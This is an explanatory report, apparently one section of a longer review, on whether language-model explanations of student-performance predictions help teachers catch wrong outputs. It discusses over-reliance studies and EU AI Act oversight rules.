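Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) built a system of this type, *iLLuMinaTE*, for online courses. A recurrent network predicts from the first five weeks whether a student will pass, and LIME or one of two counterfactual methods explains the prediction. A language model then selects the causes to mention, following a theory of explanation from philosophy or psychology, and rewrites its selection as short advice. One theory, for example, favours causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control. This improves the advice but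 can leave out the most important reason for a prediction if the student can't change it.

In a test, 114 university students were asked to imagine that the feedback concerned their own courses. They preferred the rewritten explanations 89.52% of the time. This is still a clear preference, although each comparison offered three rewritten explanations and one original, so random choice would have favoured a rewritten one 75% of the time. The students also rated one of the rewritten versions 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the originals.

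Swamy and colleagues also checked whether the texts were faithful to the results they were meant to explain, mostly by having GPT-4o answer yes/no questions about them. With one simple prompt, only 45% of the texts based on LIME drew their analysis solely from LIME's results. When the language model first had to restate the question, the figure rose to 98.5%. A prompt's wording can thus determine whether a student reads LIME's results or the language model's own ideas about studying. These checks don't test whether LIME's results accurately describe the network. The texts were about equally readable whichever explanation method they came from, so a student who reads one gets no hint of any disagreement between the methods.

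The students then chose an action for the following week, and the researchers edited simulated students' records to reflect those choices. Average predicted performance improved by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. A network made these predictions from the edited records, so they don't show that anyone would learn more.

Teachers like such texts too. Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, showed 12 university educators three versions of a dashboard of two simulated students' skills: one without text, one with explanations written by human teachers, and one with explanations written by a language model. The educators rated the language model's account of the skills 1.34 standard deviations above the teachers' account, and its study recommendations 0.95 above theirs. This may be largely because the language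 model's texts were longer and more detailed. The educators did not have to find errors, and their scores for understanding the system hardly differed between the versions. In *Tell Me Why*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help teachers diagnose problem behaviour and to explain its recommendations in prose. In a preliminary study with 22 trainee teachers, those who received the explanations reported more trust.

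In the largest recent experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from SHAP, LIME and other methods for seven decisions outside education, such as rating credit risk. People saw the charts with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained most. Statistically, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the rise in trust.

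The texts may have raised trust by helping people understand the charts. However, Truss and colleagues did not test understanding, and they acknowledge that the texts may instead have created an illusion of it. Although each text had six parts, people spent only about 5% longer on the page, which was not a significant difference. The language model was also instructed to mention any accuracy improvements from the original research. The text for a circuit-board inspection system, for example, stated that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but does not explain the prediction on the screen.

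Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, controlled for the content of the text. They had language models turn SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into text, then had language models, standing in for human readers, estimate the size of each forecast's error. Some of these judges received a text written for a different week. Lukassen and colleagues call this a placebo, but it is closer to a false explanation, because the text is specific and fluent but describes the wrong case.

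| Text shown with the forecast | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither text significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The correct text significantly raised their confidence. The wrong text also raised it, though not quite significantly (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two texts was not significant. When the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs, the texts made the judges worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026 and may not react as teachers would. The experiment is easy to repeat with teachers by showing some of them the text for another student.

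A developer can at least make the second step, from attribution to text, easy to check. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes texts about how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. The average effect is 0.2289, and one student's is 0.2150. The text must state the size of each contribution to this difference, such as +0.0382 for the student's below-average socio-economic status, and the numbers must add up exactly. The language model may interpret them only with phrases from a short list derived from the fitted model. A program could therefore reject any text that changes or omits a number, but this check would not detect a wrong attribution.

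## Whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions

Researchers have to count people's decisions about right and wrong predictions separately to find out whether explanations help people notice the wrong ones, because trust ratings don't show this.

### How researchers measure reliance

In a two-step design, a person studies a student's record and makes a prediction, then sees the model's output and makes a final prediction. The cases that matter most are those where the first prediction and the output differ. Suppose Ana's teacher expects her to pass, but the course flags her. If the teacher switches to the model's prediction and Ana passes, the teacher has over-relied on the model. If the teacher keeps the first prediction and Ana fails, the teacher has under-relied on it. The two rates are

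$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to a wrong output}}{\text{right first answers followed by a wrong output}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{refusals to switch to a right output}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by a right output}}$$

In some experiments, people see the model's prediction immediately, so they give no first answer of their own. Researchers then count how often people are wrong when the model is wrong. This count includes mistakes that people would have made anyway, so researchers need to compare it with the same count for people who work without the model.

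Overall accuracy can't replace these measures. Suppose a teacher makes predictions for 100 students, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| Correct predictions | Model right (80 students) | Model wrong (20 students) | All 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Teacher with the model | 72 | 6 | 78 |

The teacher's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but mistakes about the 20 students the model gets wrong rise from 6 to 14. In general, if the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the change in accuracy is

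$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

where *g* is the teacher's gain when the model is right and *l* is the loss when it is wrong. Here the gain is 0.20 and the loss 0.40, but the gain applies to four times as many students. A teacher who copied every output would do even better, with 80% accuracy, and would catch none of the errors.

### When people read explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used the two-step design for a task much like a real warning system's. Paid online participants saw the records of 15 Portuguese university students, including their grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each would complete their studies or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases. The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw no explanation. The other three saw how important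 each feature was, one through highlighting in the record, one in a bar chart and one in a text.

Participants' first predictions were right 65.5% of the time, and their final predictions, made after seeing the AI's, were right 72.3% of the time. These figures combine all four groups, so they show the benefit of seeing the AI's prediction, not of seeing an explanation. Participants still did no better than the AI alone, which was right 73.3% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its prediction in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong. Together, these percentages imply that in every 100 decisions, about 12 wrong first answers became right and about 5 right ones became wrong.

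Many participants barely looked at the explanations. In the text and bar-chart groups, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the incorrect answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. However, the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so people had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, participants took about half as long over the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

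This makes errors that a person shares with the AI very hard to catch. When the AI confirmed a participant's prediction, the participant reversed it in only 0.68% of cases. If Ana's teacher and the model make the same mistake about her, even a perfectly faithful explanation is unlikely to help, because the teacher will probably not study it. Neither reliance rate includes such cases, since both cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

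### Persuasion without better judgement

Compared with no explanation, a text explanation multiplied the odds that participants would switch to the AI's answer by 6.5, and a bar chart multiplied them by 4.9. Highlighting had no significant effect. For example, if 30% of participants switched without an explanation, about 74% would switch with a text. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for text runs from about 2 to 22. Participants also took 4.0 times as long to make their final decision with a text as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 1.9 times as long with highlighting.

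More switching is useful only if people mostly switch to right answers.

| Participants and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Participants without AI experience followed the text almost as often when it supported a wrong prediction as when it supported a right one. Participants with AI experience were harder to persuade with text, but they followed bar charts slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance, and each format group had only 63 to 74 people.

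The comparison between formats is also weakened because the groups saw different kinds of predictions. The no-explanation and highlighting groups took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance instead of using a model. They then calculated how well each feature fitted those answers, so the highlighting did not explain a model's predictions. The text and bar-chart groups saw predictions from a trained model, explained with SHAP. Some of the difference in switching may therefore come from the predictions rather than the format.

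*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing every participant every format. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, for instance by recognising effort instead of only writing "good job". GPT-4, a language model from 2023, supplied a verdict, and the researchers selected the cases so that it was right in 16 of every 20. The table shows the trained tutors' results.

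| What the tutors saw | Correct overall | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% | 65.4% | 20.2% |
| Verdict and text | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Verdict, highlighting and text | 72.9% | 71.8% | 16.0% |

With a text, the tutors were right 3 percentage points more often than without AI, but their error rate where the AI was wrong rose from 51.6% to 75.0%. In the formula above, the gain of 9.5 points in the 80% of cases where the AI was right adds 7.6 points to their overall accuracy, and the loss of 23.4 points in the other 20% subtracts 4.7. If tutors reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than 71% of the time, they would do worse than on their own.

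Chen and colleagues count the whole 75.0% as over-reliance, but the tutors got about half of these cases wrong without any AI, so only the increase can be due to the AI. Seeing the AI's prediction alone accounts for 14.4 points of that increase, and adding the text explanation accounts for another 9. Across all 95 participants, text explanations significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and neither format significantly improved accuracy.

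The written explanations seem to have made tutors more willing to agree with predictions without making them better at judging when to agree. When tutors saw only the prediction, they accepted 79.4% of correct predictions and 66.0% of wrong ones, a gap of about 13 percentage points. When they also saw a written explanation, they accepted 84.4% and 75.0%, a gap of about 9 points.

The other participants followed the AI more than the tutors did. Averaged over all conditions, they were right more often (74.7% compared with 71.2%) but also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Chen and colleagues describe this as novices relying on the AI too much and experts relying on it too little. However, the tutors were 22 years old on average and did no better than the others without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people who are better at the task would react. Participants could also do well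 by simply following the AI, because it was more accurate than either group.

### How teachers respond to disagreement and to AI labels

Two experiments with current or future teachers help show how teachers treat an AI's output, though neither used explanations. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues had 59 trainee teachers predict the final grades of 25 students from eight features, such as absences and earlier grades. One group saw a random forest's prediction before deciding, and the other made a first prediction without it. After each student, the trainees rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

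Among trainees who saw the AI's prediction first, average trust was 6.04 when their decision matched it and 4.41 when it didn't. In the other group, the figures were 5.89 and 4.12. The trainees weren't told whether their decisions or the AI's predictions were correct, so they seem to have judged the predictions by whether they agreed with them. In the first group, part of the difference may arise because trainees who trusted a prediction were more likely to adopt it.

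Losing trust in the AI after disagreeing with it protects a teacher against errors only if the teacher's own judgement is right. In one of the study's statistical models, trainees who were more confident in their decisions made larger errors, so confidence was a poor guide to when they should overrule the AI. Wang and colleagues did not score wrong AI predictions separately, so the fall in trust doesn't show whether anyone caught the AI's errors.

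In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested directly whether teachers correct wrong scores. They gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and asked for a revised mark. Some scores were too harsh and others too lenient. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part.

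When the score was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were on average 22% further from an objective rating if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. An average error of 10 points with the human label, for example, would be 12.2 points with the AI label. The label made no detectable difference when scores were lenient, so the result is narrower than the university's headline suggests. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. Since every score was wrong, the experiment can't show how often teachers reject correct ones.

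None of the four experiments combines explanations, practising teachers, predictions of student performance and separate results for wrong outputs.

| Study | Explanations | Participants | Task | Separate results for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | yes | paid online participants | predicting dropout | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | tutors and others | judging tutors' praise | yes |
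| Wang and colleagues | no | trainee teachers | predicting grades | no |
| Goulas and colleagues | no | practising teachers | correcting marks | yes, every score was wrong |

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats educational AI as high-risk only for certain uses, which are listed in Annex III and reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The third point of the annex covers educational systems intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes (including when the results steer a student's learning), assess what level of education a person can receive, or detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

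The list doesn't mention dropout flags, so whether it covers one depends on what the flag is for. A system that predicts a fail from quiz marks and then assigns easier material arguably evaluates learning outcomes to steer learning. A system that uses logins and unpaid fees to predict that a student will leave is harder to fit under that heading, because leaving is not a learning outcome. If the university uses the flag to decide whether the student may continue to the next level, the third use could apply.

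The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so having a teacher review the flag doesn't change its classification. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, and predicting one student's behaviour from personal data very likely counts as profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for comment until 23 June 2026, with a final version to follow, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A university with a dropout model should check the model's purpose against the latest version.

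For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires developers to make effective oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically. Article 26 requires the school or university to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that these people must catch.

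Students have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act. They can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This does not entitle them to a SHAP chart, and the Act does not explicitly require AI to be explainable, according to a 2025 report by the European Digital Education Hub, an online community for educators. Ana would probably have no claim under Article 86 if her flag led only to a phone call, but she might if she lost her place on a course because of it. The university would then have to explain what its staff decided as well as what the model predicted.

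Kieser and colleagues also cite Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which gives people the right to access the logic behind automated decisions about them. That right applies mainly to decisions made without human involvement, so it may not cover a warning that a teacher reviews.

Most of the duties for high-risk educational systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030, and this could matter for state schools and public universities. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems start only in December 2027,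 so a student who invoked it earlier would face the objection that no system was yet legally defined as high-risk.

The amendment also relaxed the rule on staff training. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Official technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development.

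### Whether schools can rely on teachers to catch errors

The experiments don't support relying on teachers to catch wrong predictions, with or without an explanation. In the experiment most like a warning system, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one about a third of the time. Text explanations were the most persuasive but did not clearly help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. General familiarity with technology doesn't reliably help either. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people with AI experience were harder to mislead overall, but the technologically confident teachers in Greece deferred more.

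But the teachers in these experiments didn't know the students, whereas at work they would. Ana's teacher may know about her evening job, or that she has just caught up on her quizzes. This knowledge could help the teacher catch an error that no participant could have found in a table of features, but it could also make the teacher wrongly confident. Only an experiment with teachers' own students would show which effect is stronger.

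Even an excellent reviewer can correct only the predictions they are shown. In an example from Kieser and colleagues, a system makes predictions for 1,000 students, 50 of whom will fail an exam. It flags 80 students, but only 30 of them fail, so it misses the other 20. A teacher who reviews only the flagged students can dismiss up to 50 false alarms but won't find the 20 who were missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged students would give the teacher some chance of finding them.

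False alarms are also much more common among these flags than wrong outputs were in the experiments. Five in eight flags are wrong, compared with about one in four of the predictions that Spillner and colleagues used. A teacher would therefore need to be sceptical, but one who dismissed a third of the flags at random would miss about 10 of the 30 students who need help.

Asking teachers to make their own prediction before they see the model's may help more than adding an explanation. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which designs that made people think first, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. Asking for a prediction first could also make teachers rely too little on the model. In the dropout experiment, people who had spent longer on their first prediction were less likely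 to change it.

A university can measure both effects before it relies on its staff. It could show them records from an earlier year, when the results are known, including cases the model got wrong in both directions. Staff would make a prediction, see the model's output with or without an explanation, and decide again. The university would then know how many wrong flags staff accept, how many correct ones they dismiss, and whether the explanation changes either number.
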